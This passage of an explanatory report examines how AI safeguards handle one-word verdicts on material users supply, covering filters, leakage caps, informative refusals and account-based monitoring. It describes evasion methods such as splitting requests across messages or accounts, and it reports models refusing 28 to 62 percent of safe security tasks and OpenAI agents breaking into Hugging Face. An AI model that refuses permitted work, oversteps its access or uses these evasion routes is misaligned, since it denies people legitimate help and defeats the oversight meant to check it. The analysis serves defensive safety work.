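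Selection outputs belong with the decision tasks, where people usually struggle to know when to overrule the AI. If a quiz contestant gets 60 percent of the questions right alone and has a helper who is right 90 percent of the time, the contestant would score 90 percent by always following the helper, but 84 percent by ignoring the helper on a random fifth of the questions. In the second case the helper still provides a lot of uplift, with U at 1.4 (84/60), but S is about 0.93 (84/90) because the contestant's own judgement lowers the score.

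Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that when people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together tended to beat both. When the AI alone did better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. The novices in the computer trial fit the second pattern. The specialists in Anthropic's crop exercise may fit the first, since they caught problems that the model had missed, but the exercise did not compare them with people or models working alone.

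The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly concern everyday or professional judgements with known answers, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models or long technical projects. The experiments do suggest that a novice and an expert would use the same verdict differently. A novice gains most by following a reliable model without question but has no good way to tell whether it is reliable, while an expert is more likely to notice a bad recommendation but has less to gain from a good one.

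## How safeguards treat requests to judge supplied material

Developers don't yet know how much a bare verdict helps a novice, but they already have to decide when a model may give one. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they run filters, often smaller AI models, that check what users send and what the main model replies. One-word verdicts are difficult for both methods to handle because the word itself is harmless.

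### What a filter can learn from "C"

Suppose a school lets pupils use a chatbot for homework but not during online tests. One pupil pastes in a test question with four options, and the chatbot replies "C". Another asks which of four essay titles is best and gets the same reply. A filter that reads only the output receives "C" both times, so it must allow or block both. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because only the questions differ. If one such reply in 500 answers a test question, blocking them all stops 499 legitimate answers for each one that breaks the rule.

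An input filter checks the pupil's message, including the pasted question, so it can detect the forbidden request. But it runs before the model replies, so it can't detect whether the model would have answered or refused. A filter on the whole exchange checks the message and the reply together. A school could also block a whole subject during the test, which would stop both the pupil with the test question and everyone else studying that subject.

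| Filter | Can it tell what "C" refers to? | Can it tell whether the model answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | No | Yes |
| Input only | Yes | No |
| Whole exchange | Yes | Yes |
| Whole subject | Only the topic | It doesn't need to |

Developers commonly check both the user's prompt and the model's response. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that can classify an input on its own or return scores alongside a generated response. Programmers can use the results to block content, send it to a human reviewer or act against an account. Microsoft provides similar checks, with adjustable sensitivity, for AI features in Windows. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect when a user asks the model to do a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output.

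When a model outputs a selection, safeguards have to rely almost entirely on the input check, which can fail if it covers too little of the conversation. A pupil might paste the test question in one message and write "And the third one?" in the next. A filter that checks only the latest message would then miss the test question, just as a filter that checks only the reply would.

A classifier that reads the whole exchange still can't determine how much a verdict helps. That depends on whether the verdict is right, and a small classifier usually has less knowledge of the subject than the model it is checking. In practice it has to rely on the topic and the type of request. One of Anthropic's safeguards plans combines real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look afterwards for attempts to defeat the safeguards. A later check can use more computing power and context, but it can't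 take back a verdict the user has already received.

### OpenAI's exception for supplied material

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that a model should comply with limited requests to "transform or analyze" material the user supplies, even if the result would otherwise count as restricted or sensitive content. Examples include translating, summarising, classifying and correcting grammar. The user has to supply the text itself, not just a link or a title.

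The exception covers dangerous knowledge as well as offensive text. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version allowed models to transform restricted content, including information hazards, but never sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that someone who already has a text gains little from a reformatted or translated copy, which many other tools could produce. It adds that people have legitimate reasons to classify sensitive material, such as content moderation.

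The October 2025 version also limits the model's output to material from the user's own input. The model should not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or "clarify or correct" instructions that someone intends to use for harm. A separate rule against facilitating illicit behaviour forbids giving guidance or improving a user's plans. A claim to be doing legitimate research doesn't lift these restrictions.

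A request to "classify" supplied material can be a question about the text or about the world, and either could be answered in one word. A moderator might ask whether a post breaks a website's rules, which is a question about what kind of text it is. Someone who asks which of ten methods works wants to know a fact about the world that the descriptions of the methods may not contain.

An answer that only names a choice, such as "the seventh", arguably satisfies the rule that output must come from the user's input, because it gives only an item's position on the user's list. But OpenAI's justification doesn't fit such an answer. The user has the ten recipes but lacks the judgement to choose among them, which a spell-checker or translation program can't supply. The ban on corrections doesn't settle whether such judgements are allowed either. "Recipe 4 needs more water" is a correction, but "recipe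 4 will fail" only tells the beginner to change something or try another recipe.

The rule against facilitation is a better guide. Telling someone which version of a harmful plan will work is guidance in the ordinary sense, and replacing a bad step with a better one from the user's own list improves the plan. A model that follows the spirit of the document should therefore refuse, but the document explicitly mentions corrections and leaves confirmations open to interpretation.

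OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention any change to the exception, though both mention other small edits.

Anthropic says its biology filters restrict content by subject and purpose, regardless of who supplied the material. The classifier is based on a set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, defining what content is allowed and what is restricted. A request to check a hazardous laboratory method can therefore trigger the filter, just as a request to write one can. This avoids the need to define "classify", but it also catches people who have good reasons to want the check.

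### Nine models and 1,357 harmful texts

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, respond to ordinary requests that come with harmful material. They had a model without safety training write harmful texts and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. Two people checked 400 of these and judged all 400 harmful.

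The researchers then combined every text with nine everyday tasks, which gave 12,213 replies per model. Three tasks (translating, polishing and summarising) relied mainly on the supplied text. Three others, such as explaining or extending the text, also drew on the model's own knowledge. The last three used the text mostly as a starting point for new writing. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation service to identify harmful replies.

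On average, the nine models gave a harmful reply for 51 percent of the texts when asked to translate them, 40 percent when asked to summarise them and 35 percent when asked to explain them. When asked to write new posts on the same topic, they gave harmful replies only 7 percent of the time. Newer models were not consistently more cautious. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in 36 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 4 percent for Llama 3, a small model from 2024.

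Part of the difficulty seems to be that models don't always examine the material. In a smaller test with 94 hateful texts, the researchers told six models to check the text for safety before translating it. Five produced harmful translations less than 5 percent of the time, and the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 100 percent to 28 percent. The models could recognise the problem when told to look for it. Some external filters also became less reliable when harmful passages were only part of a longer document, but checking the document in sections restored much of their reliability.

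Chu and colleagues count a harmful translation as a failure, and point out that a professional code requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public. But OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception that allows a model to translate or summarise sensitive content if the user supplied it. The exception covers graphic violence, the category on which models did worst. Some of GPT-5.2's "failures" may therefore be behaviour that OpenAI intended.

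The study is only distantly related to verification, because none of its nine tasks involves giving a yes, a choice, a score or a ranking. The texts concern hate, harassment, self-harm, sex and violence, where the main concern is usually the text itself and seldom whether a technical method works. The harmful translations and summaries came almost entirely from the user's text, with average scores above 4.9 out of 5 on a measure of how closely a reply follows its source. In those tasks the models mostly restated harmful material the user already had, whereas a verdict on a method would add knowledge the user lacked.

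The scoring looked for harm in the text of the reply, so it couldn't have detected a harmful verdict. In a sample of 600 replies, automatic classifiers of this kind agreed with human judges only about 80 percent of the time, even though most replies were long enough to contain recognisable content.

The finding that an ordinary-sounding task can distract a model from the material attached to it probably does carry over to requests for judgment, since "Which of these is best?" is as ordinary a request as "Translate this". This study did not test whether models answer it as readily when the material is dangerous.

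### Scoring how far a reply advances a task

Some newer benchmarks are meant to measure how much a reply helps, which is closer to uplift than a count of harmful words. Whether they could detect the help given by a one-word answer depends on where they measure it.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, wrote 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones that use similar vocabulary, across twelve disciplines. They score each reply to a hazardous question as

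S = H × R × (E + N) ÷ 8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E, for executability, is how completely the reply would let someone carry out the task, from 1 to 4. N, for net-new risk, is how much the reply adds to public information, also from 1 to 4.

Splitting the judgement in this way made experts more consistent. Three doctoral researchers rated replies to 173 questions, spending almost an hour and a half on each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.57 for a single overall harm rating, 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk. The automatic version of the combined score also matched the experts better than the best earlier method did, at 0.77 compared with 0.41 on a related scale.

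The automatic version rates executability by writing a ten-item checklist from the question and looking for each item in the reply. The checklist covers the resources, steps and tests of success that a complete answer needs, and the reply "the seventh" contains none of them. The automatic version rates net-new risk by extracting technical claims from the reply and searching for them online. "The seventh" contains no such claim, so the system would have to reconstruct one from the question before it could search.

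A one-word answer would therefore probably get the lowest rating, 1, on both scales. For a question with a severity of 4, that gives a score of 1 (4 × 1 × 2/8), compared with 4 for a complete and novel answer and 0 for a refusal. The wrong choice would also score 1, as would a rambling reply with no useful content, so the score would record that the model had answered but not whether the answer helped.

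The checklist gives no credit for steps the user already has. If a user's ten documents contain a full procedure and the user needs to know only which document is right, a verdict that identifies it would appear to give almost no help. A final AI reviewer can overrule the ratings from the checklist and the search, so the verdict could score higher if the reviewer took into account what the verdict confirmed.

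Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, instead ask how much work remains after a correct reply. Their benchmark has 430 tasks involving known software flaws, each with three stages: explaining the flaw, demonstrating that it exists, and using it to cause damage. Three security experts rated the demonstrations from 1 (a minimal correct demonstration leaves most of the work undone) to 4 (almost nothing remains). Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5 percent of the time and agreed 82.4 percent of the time on whether a demonstration fell in the lower or upper half. The benchmark uses the midpoint of the scale to separate safe requests from risky ones.

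The researchers checked the ratings by having two AI models attempt the last stage with and without a finished demonstration. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without the demonstration and 26 with it, and MiMo V2.6 Pro improved from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek improved only from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, which could be chance, while MiMo improved from 11 to 18. Both models also needed far less computing with the demonstration at both levels.

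The work a user has left after a reply doesn't depend on the reply's length, so measuring it suits selection outputs better than SciHazard's checklist does. A correct answer of "the seventh" saves the beginner baker every failed loaf. But the published scale has no level for such an answer, because its levels describe what a piece of code can do. The scale also assumes that the reply is correct, so a model's accuracy has to be measured separately.

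When users supply the candidates, a scale that measures remaining work would need a separate baseline for each user. In CyberDualEval, everyone starts a demonstration task from the same code and description, so less remaining work means that the reply contributed more. Users with their own lists may start from very different positions. Suppose two beginners each ask a model to choose from a list of bread recipes, and it answers "the seventh". Both have one loaf left to bake, but if one has already baked eight of the recipes and the other has baked none, the answer saved the second beginner much more work.

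### What broad restrictions cost

The simplest way to stop a model from confirming dangerous methods is to stop it from discussing the subject. This affects people such as teachers checking a worksheet on infectious disease, moderators deciding whether a post contains real instructions, and safety officers reviewing a laboratory's plans. Their work often consists of judgments that would worry a developer if someone else asked for them.

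In computer security, there is already evidence that models refuse legitimate work. CyberDualEval tested seven models whose weights are not public. Five refused every risky request but also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. The other two complied with some risky requests and were poor at telling more dangerous demonstrations from less dangerous ones. Saebo and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help with some of the defensive work. Hugging Face therefore switched to open-weight models that it could run itself.

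Anthropic accepted a similar drawback in biology when it released Claude Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions on that model and sent them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in the subject. Tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and Anthropic expected refining the filter first to delay the release by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers.

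In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, the change cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help more with laboratory results, symptoms, biology lessons and doctors' clinical work.

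The 85 percent figure covers only false alarms. A filter can reduce these by getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or by letting more requests of every kind through. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses harmful requests. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

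The change helped the teacher more than the safety officer. Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 because the same work can have medical or malicious uses. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* confirms that the next version also redirects life-science research to Opus models.

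When a question is redirected from Fable 5 to Opus 5, the user gets an answer from a weaker model, which may still be good at judging. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists only of selection questions, Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is based. A single test can't show how the two compare on long research projects, and Opus 5 may refuse some redirected requests. But how much protection redirecting a request for a verdict provides depends on how much worse Opus 5 is at judging, and that gap may be smaller than the gap in overall ability.

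In computer security, Anthropic has begun to separate judging from making. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software, but requests to write code that exploits them still go to an Opus model, as do requests to find flaws in programs without their source code. This change and other refinements reduced interruptions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, by about 60 percent per session. CyberDualEval similarly counts explaining a flaw as safe and exploiting it as risky. This division would be harder to defend in biology if a correct verdict on a method were what an attacker lacked.

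A safety officer and someone planning harm can also paste in the same document and ask the same question. Even a perfect filter on the whole exchange couldn't tell them apart, because they differ in who they are and what they will do with the answer. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program addresses this by checking the user. Approved professionals can use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with filters designed for research work. When Anthropic released the model, it had enrolled only the first participants and limited access to organisations in the United States, so most laboratories with hazardous plans to review still had to use the weaker model.

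## Limiting what the answers reveal

A filter allows or blocks one reply at a time, but Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting how much a whole series of replies can teach an adversary. They measure this as impermissible information leakage, which is how far the replies raise the adversary's belief in a dangerous correct answer. They call any system that keeps this leakage under a fixed cap an information censorship mechanism.

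### Capping expected leakage

The cap, ε, limits the expected leakage over k exchanges, averaged over the replies the model might give. It must hold for any k questions a person could ask and for every starting belief the developer thinks an adversary might have.

To show what such a mechanism could look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. Each time a user asks something, the system either passes on the model's reply or returns a safe text that carries no information, such as an empty string. For one exchange, the probability of passing on the reply is

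t = ε ÷ L

where L is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause. If L is below the cap, the system always passes on the reply.

Suppose a quiz question has four equally likely options, so naming the right one reveals 2 bits. If the cap is 0.5 bits on average, t is one quarter, so the contestant gets the answer one time in four and a blank otherwise. The blank reveals nothing about the answer, because chance alone decides when it appears.

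The cap limits only the average amount of information revealed. One contestant in four still learns the whole answer, much as Smith's all-or-nothing program occasionally prints the entire secret. If a single disclosure could do great harm, a developer may care more about that 25 percent chance than about the average of 0.5 bits.

Contestants who get a blank can also ask again. To keep the total under 0.5 bits over ten exchanges, the developer can cap each exchange at 0.05 bits, which lowers t to one in 40. A contestant who asks ten times then has a 22 percent chance of getting at least one reply, and the expected leakage is about 0.45 bits.

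Dividing the cap by the number of exchanges doesn't always work, because some replies reveal more together than separately. For example, a player may want to know whether two face-down cards are the same colour, when each is equally likely to be red or black. Learning either card's colour leaves the chance of a match at 50 percent, but learning both shows whether they match. Two replies that each leak nothing on their own can therefore leak 1 bit together. Glukhov and colleagues' limit for k exchanges is k times the cap for one exchange, plus a term for this kind of dependence. The extra term is zero if, apart from independent noise, every reply depends only on the answer to the dangerous question.

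Even then, a developer can't estimate the total leak from typical replies. In the four-option quiz, a "no" to one wrong option raises the contestant's belief in the right one from 25 to 33 percent, which leaks 0.14 bits. Three such replies leave only the right option and together leak 2 bits, nearly five times the 0.42 bits expected from tripling the first leak. The developer has to base the cap on the question that can leak the most. Here that is the question about the right option, because a "yes" leaks all 2 bits at once.

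### What the cap costs and requires

If honest users get nothing from a blank reply, the average value they get from the model is proportional to t. When only one reply in 40 contains an answer, they lose 97.5 percent of that value on every question the mechanism applies to.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every mechanism that respects the cap, including ones that don't use random blanks. An honest user's expected gain in information can't exceed the sum of ε, the difference between the user's starting beliefs and an adversary's, and the amount the reply teaches the adversary about harmless answers. A user with an unrelated question can therefore still learn a lot. But a laboratory safety officer who asks the same question as an adversary and starts with the same beliefs can learn no more than ε about the dangerous answer.

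Under the second quantity, a mechanism can also be more informative if its replies make adversaries more confident in harmless conclusions. If the reply is only a verdict, this could mean telling someone that a working method fails. A safety officer who received the same false reply might approve something dangerous.

To apply the scheme, a developer would need a list of the dangerous questions, the answers that count as dangerous, and the range of beliefs adversaries might hold. It would also have to find L, the worst leakage any input could cause, and Glukhov and colleagues note that checking every combination of questions gets harder as k grows. The list is especially hard to write for selection outputs, because when users bring their own candidates, "Which of these ten will work?" is a new question each time, and the developer may not know the answer.

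### When a refusal is an answer

Random refusals reveal nothing, but models and filters usually refuse for a reason. If a model answers "no" for every bread recipe that will fail and refuses to answer for every recipe that will work, a beginner will soon learn that a refusal means the recipe works.

A model's refusals can reveal information about which recipes work even if the pattern is imperfect. If half of all recipes work, and the model declines to judge 90 percent of the working ones and 10 percent of the others, then whether it declines provides 0.53 bits of information about whether a recipe works. A verdict that is right 90 percent of the time provides the same amount, so the refusals are just as informative even if the replies themselves contain nothing useful.

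*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* gives an example of how refusing to answer a question can reveal private information. A website asks whether a user is between 24 and 30, and the user doesn't want the site to become more than 15 percent certain of their exact age. Suppose the rule is to reject the question whenever a truthful answer would push the site's belief in the real age above 15 percent. If a truthful answer would do so only if the user were 27, a site that knows the rule can infer the user's age from the rejection.

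Database researchers met the same problem in systems called auditors, which decide whether answering one more question would expose a secret. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, gives an example by Kobbi Nissim. Suppose three pupils have secret quiz marks. Someone asks for the total, and the auditor answers 15. The person then asks for the highest mark, and the auditor refuses. If the highest mark were 6 or more, revealing it wouldn't show which pupil had it, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The refusal therefore reveals that the highest mark is 5, which means that all three pupils scored 5.

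A refusal and a later answer can also reveal secret information together. In another of Nissim's examples, three secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop anyone from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the total of the first two numbers, which shows that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then gives the total of the second and third as 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

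The remedy, from *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, is to make every refusal predictable. An auditor is simulatable if someone who knows only the questions so far and the earlier answers could predict whether it will refuse the latest question. Its decision then can't depend on the secret, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the secret. In the quiz example, the auditor would always refuse to give the highest mark after giving the total, because for some possible marks the answer would expose all three. It would refuse even in the many cases where answering would do no harm.

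For a language model, the equivalent rule is to base refusals on the request and the earlier conversation, never on whether the method would work. A filter that blocks a whole subject follows this rule, but one that checks the model's reply may not, for instance if it blocks "yes" and lets "no" through. A developer who wants to refuse as few requests as possible is likely to move toward this kind of filter, because a verdict that a method will fail looks harmless on its own.

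SciHazard and CyberDualEval, two newer tests of dangerous replies, sort requests by how hazardous they are. Neither compares refusals about methods that work with refusals about methods that fail, so a model could score well on either and still reveal which methods work through what it refuses.

### No comment

Governments have long treated confirming a secret as a disclosure in itself. The US Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) covers secrets that have already appeared in public, for example through a leak, and bars people with access to classified information from commenting on them to anyone without access. A comment is anything that would help an outsider find the information, or would confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. According to the bulletin, a comment can cause more damage than the publication did. The rule was still in force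 as of August 2026 in eCFR's *Title 10*, an online edition of the federal regulations, and covers nuclear information that a person only suspects is classified as well as information that is.

The bulletin applies this idea to lists as well as statements. Staff may collect publications on a general subject such as nuclear weapons, even if some contain classified information, but they must not collect only those that do. Such a collection would be a selection output. Each publication in it would already be public, but the collection would reveal which ones someone with access had picked.

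The department also warns that "no comment" can confirm a secret if staff use it selectively. It suggests replying "We do not comment on this type of information" to any question about a classified subject. Staff must not tell any outsider except the submitter that a document is under review. The department can make an exception through a formal process where safety, public health or the environment is at stake.

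The bulletin is strong evidence that security officials consider verification valuable, but weaker evidence about verification by language models. Officials who confirm a published detail may have seen the secret, while a model usually makes a prediction that could be wrong. It also doesn't estimate how much a confirmation would help anyone.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Agencies that receive requests for records have a similar rule, which lets them refuse to say whether the records exist. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the office that mediates disputes over US freedom of information requests, traces the rule to the CIA's attempt to recover a Soviet submarine that sank in the Pacific in 1968. The CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* and claimed that it would mine the ocean floor. After the press uncovered the operation in 1975, a journalist asked for the records.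 The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that they existed, because even their existence was classified. Agencies now often give this "Glomar response" to protect people's privacy too, for example when someone asks whether the police have investigated a neighbour.

Refusing to confirm or deny works only if agencies do it consistently. The US Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) describes an agency that answers nine requests about different people with "no records" and then refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, which reveals that a file exists. *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, quotes a tribunal as saying that the response would amount to an admission if authorities could use it only when they held the information.

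In one UK case, someone asked whether the Mayor of London had an official car and what it cost. The Greater London Authority refused to confirm or deny that it held the information, citing the Mayor's safety and its own consistent policy on such questions, and the regulator agreed.

These rules follow the principle behind simulatable auditing more closely when the agency responds without first checking its files. According to OGIS, US agencies ordinarily give a Glomar response without searching for the records, so the response can't depend on what a search would find. ICO likewise lets UK authorities reply without first establishing what they hold. For privacy cases, however, the Department of Justice told agencies in 1986 to search first, in case the person had died, the government had already acknowledged the investigation, or the public interest outweighed the person's privacy. It gave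 a formal finding of misconduct by a senior official as an example of a record the public had a strong interest in seeing. If agencies release such findings and otherwise neither confirm nor deny that records exist, each refusal about a senior official is a slight hint that there is no such finding.

Narrow questions are harder to answer safely than broad ones. The ICO contrasts a request for all recent complaints about banks with a request for last month's complaints about one bank branch. Confirming that there are recent complaints about banks reveals almost nothing, but confirming that there were complaints about that branch last month could damage it. Asking a model for a verdict on one particular method is a similarly narrow question. A model could sometimes give general information on a subject while declining to judge individual methods.

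The US and UK guidance both distinguish official confirmation from rumour. A UK tribunal upheld a refusal even though former police officers had discussed the subject in a BBC documentary, because an official "yes" or "no" would be a firmer basis for conclusions. In the US, a requester can overcome a Glomar response by showing that the agency has officially disclosed virtually the same information, but a leak or another agency's admission generally isn't enough.

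All these rules work by withholding many harmless answers along with the damaging ones. An agency can accept this for a few sensitive subjects, and the CIA lists ten on which it will neither confirm nor deny that it has records. A model that neither confirmed nor denied anything about biology would withhold harmless answers from teachers and doctors, as Anthropic's early restrictions on Fable 5 did.

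### Verifying warheads without revealing their design

Some systems have to give a verdict and conceal everything else. Under a disarmament treaty, a country might present an object as a nuclear warhead to be dismantled. An inspector needs to know that the object is genuine, because the country could dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons, but the country doesn't want to reveal the warhead's design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that worries about leaks have prevented practical use of such checks for more than fifty years.

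Under earlier proposals, equipment would measure the warhead in detail, and an "information barrier" would keep the sensitive measurements from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify. Both sides also have to trust the barrier, because the equipment behind it has recorded secret information.

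Their alternative tries to avoid recording the secret. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the equivalent of a photographic negative of the reference. Measuring a matching object fills in the negative and leaves an even image, while a different object leaves an uneven one.

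An owner could try to cheat by preparing a false negative that matches a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the reference and which to use on the object. The false negative then has an even chance of being used on the genuine reference, where the mismatch would show. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. Repeating the test makes the verdict more reliable without revealing more of the design, whereas repeated questions to a server or leaderboard usually reveal more of the secret.

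*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the *Nature* version of the proposal, supported it with calculations for a test object with material removed. The calculations indicated that the method could detect such changes while revealing no information about the design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated a physical system for comparing objects in this way. Researchers are still developing other designs, including one in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) that places a mask of unknown composition between the object and the inspector's measurement.

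*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) defines the goal as revealing nothing beyond "genuine" or "hoax", but guarantees this only for an honest owner. Even in an ideal version, if the object doesn't match the reference, the uneven image can reveal something about how they differ. A match proves only that the object is the same as the reference. The paper leaves open how to establish that the reference is a real warhead, which would require classified knowledge of where it has been.

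For protocols that fall short of the ideal, *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring privacy by how much an inspector learns. The calculation needs assumptions about which details of the warhead's design matter and what the inspector already knows. Language model developers would need the same kind of information to apply Glukhov and colleagues' cap, but for millions of unknown users instead of one inspection team.

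### Screening DNA orders with a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of hazardous sequences. A public list could point people towards the hazards, and customers often want to keep their own designs confidential. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, uses cryptography so that it can check an order without showing the customer the list or seeing the customer's design in readable form.

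Even when the list is hidden, a customer learns something about what it covers whenever a company accepts or rejects an order, as with any verdict. Private screening therefore still depends on companies knowing who their customers are and investigating suspicious orders.

Warhead verification and DNA screening both conceal the information behind a verdict but release the verdict itself, because the inspector or the DNA company needs it. When someone asks a model which harmful method will work, the verdict is what the developer wants to withhold, so neither system offers a way to make a dangerous selection output safe.

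### Limits and monitoring across accounts

Every cap on total leakage depends on counting a person's questions. The simplest cap limits how many questions a person can ask, but this does little against selection, because a well-informed model can pick one recipe out of ten in a single reply. A limit low enough to matter would cut ordinary users off after a few replies.

Query limits are more useful when each answer carries little information, as in Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted messages, or when a model often makes independent mistakes.

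As well as counting a user's questions, a developer can look for patterns in them, which Brown and colleagues call a stateful defence. The system records an account's recent questions and replies, and blocks the user if the record as a whole suggests misuse. Standard monitors examine each conversation separately, so they can miss a harmful project that someone has split into ordinary-looking requests.

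Brown and colleagues cite a report about people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for help with cover letters and interview answers, which are normal requests, so the provider had to look at many conversations together to recognise the fraud.

In Brown and colleagues' tests, many existing defences struggled to identify this kind of use. The new stateful defences showed promise, but attackers kept a considerable advantage overall. Most earlier stateful defences were for image-recognition systems, and Brown and colleagues say they were the first to test defences that follow individual users of language models.

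A monitor for selection outputs would have to store what users submit as well as the replies, and so keep more private material for longer. It could also easily block a safety officer, whose normal work involves asking long series of questions about hazardous methods, unless the developer checks who users are, as Anthropic does for approved life scientists.

The main weakness of all these measures is that people can split their activity across several accounts or entries. Brown and colleagues' defence assumes that an attacker keeps using the same account, and they acknowledge that attackers may switch. The Ladder, which limits what a contest leaderboard reveals, has the same problem when contestants enter more than once.

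The earlier quiz example shows how a cap on each account can fail when a contestant uses several accounts. If one reply in 40 reveals the answer, a contestant who may ask ten times has a 22 percent chance of getting it. Five accounts allow fifty questions in total, which raises the chance to 72 percent. Their five caps of 0.5 bits add up to 2.5 bits, more than the 2 bits needed to identify the answer.

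Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, and a developer can apply one limit to everyone in an organisation. But a company's records normally cover only its own service, so someone who asks two companies for verdicts starts with no history at either. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computer without an account.

A person who uses several models can ask more questions, but the answers may not be much better, because AI judges often make the same mistakes. A company's cap on its own model matters most when that model is a much better judge than anything else the person can use.
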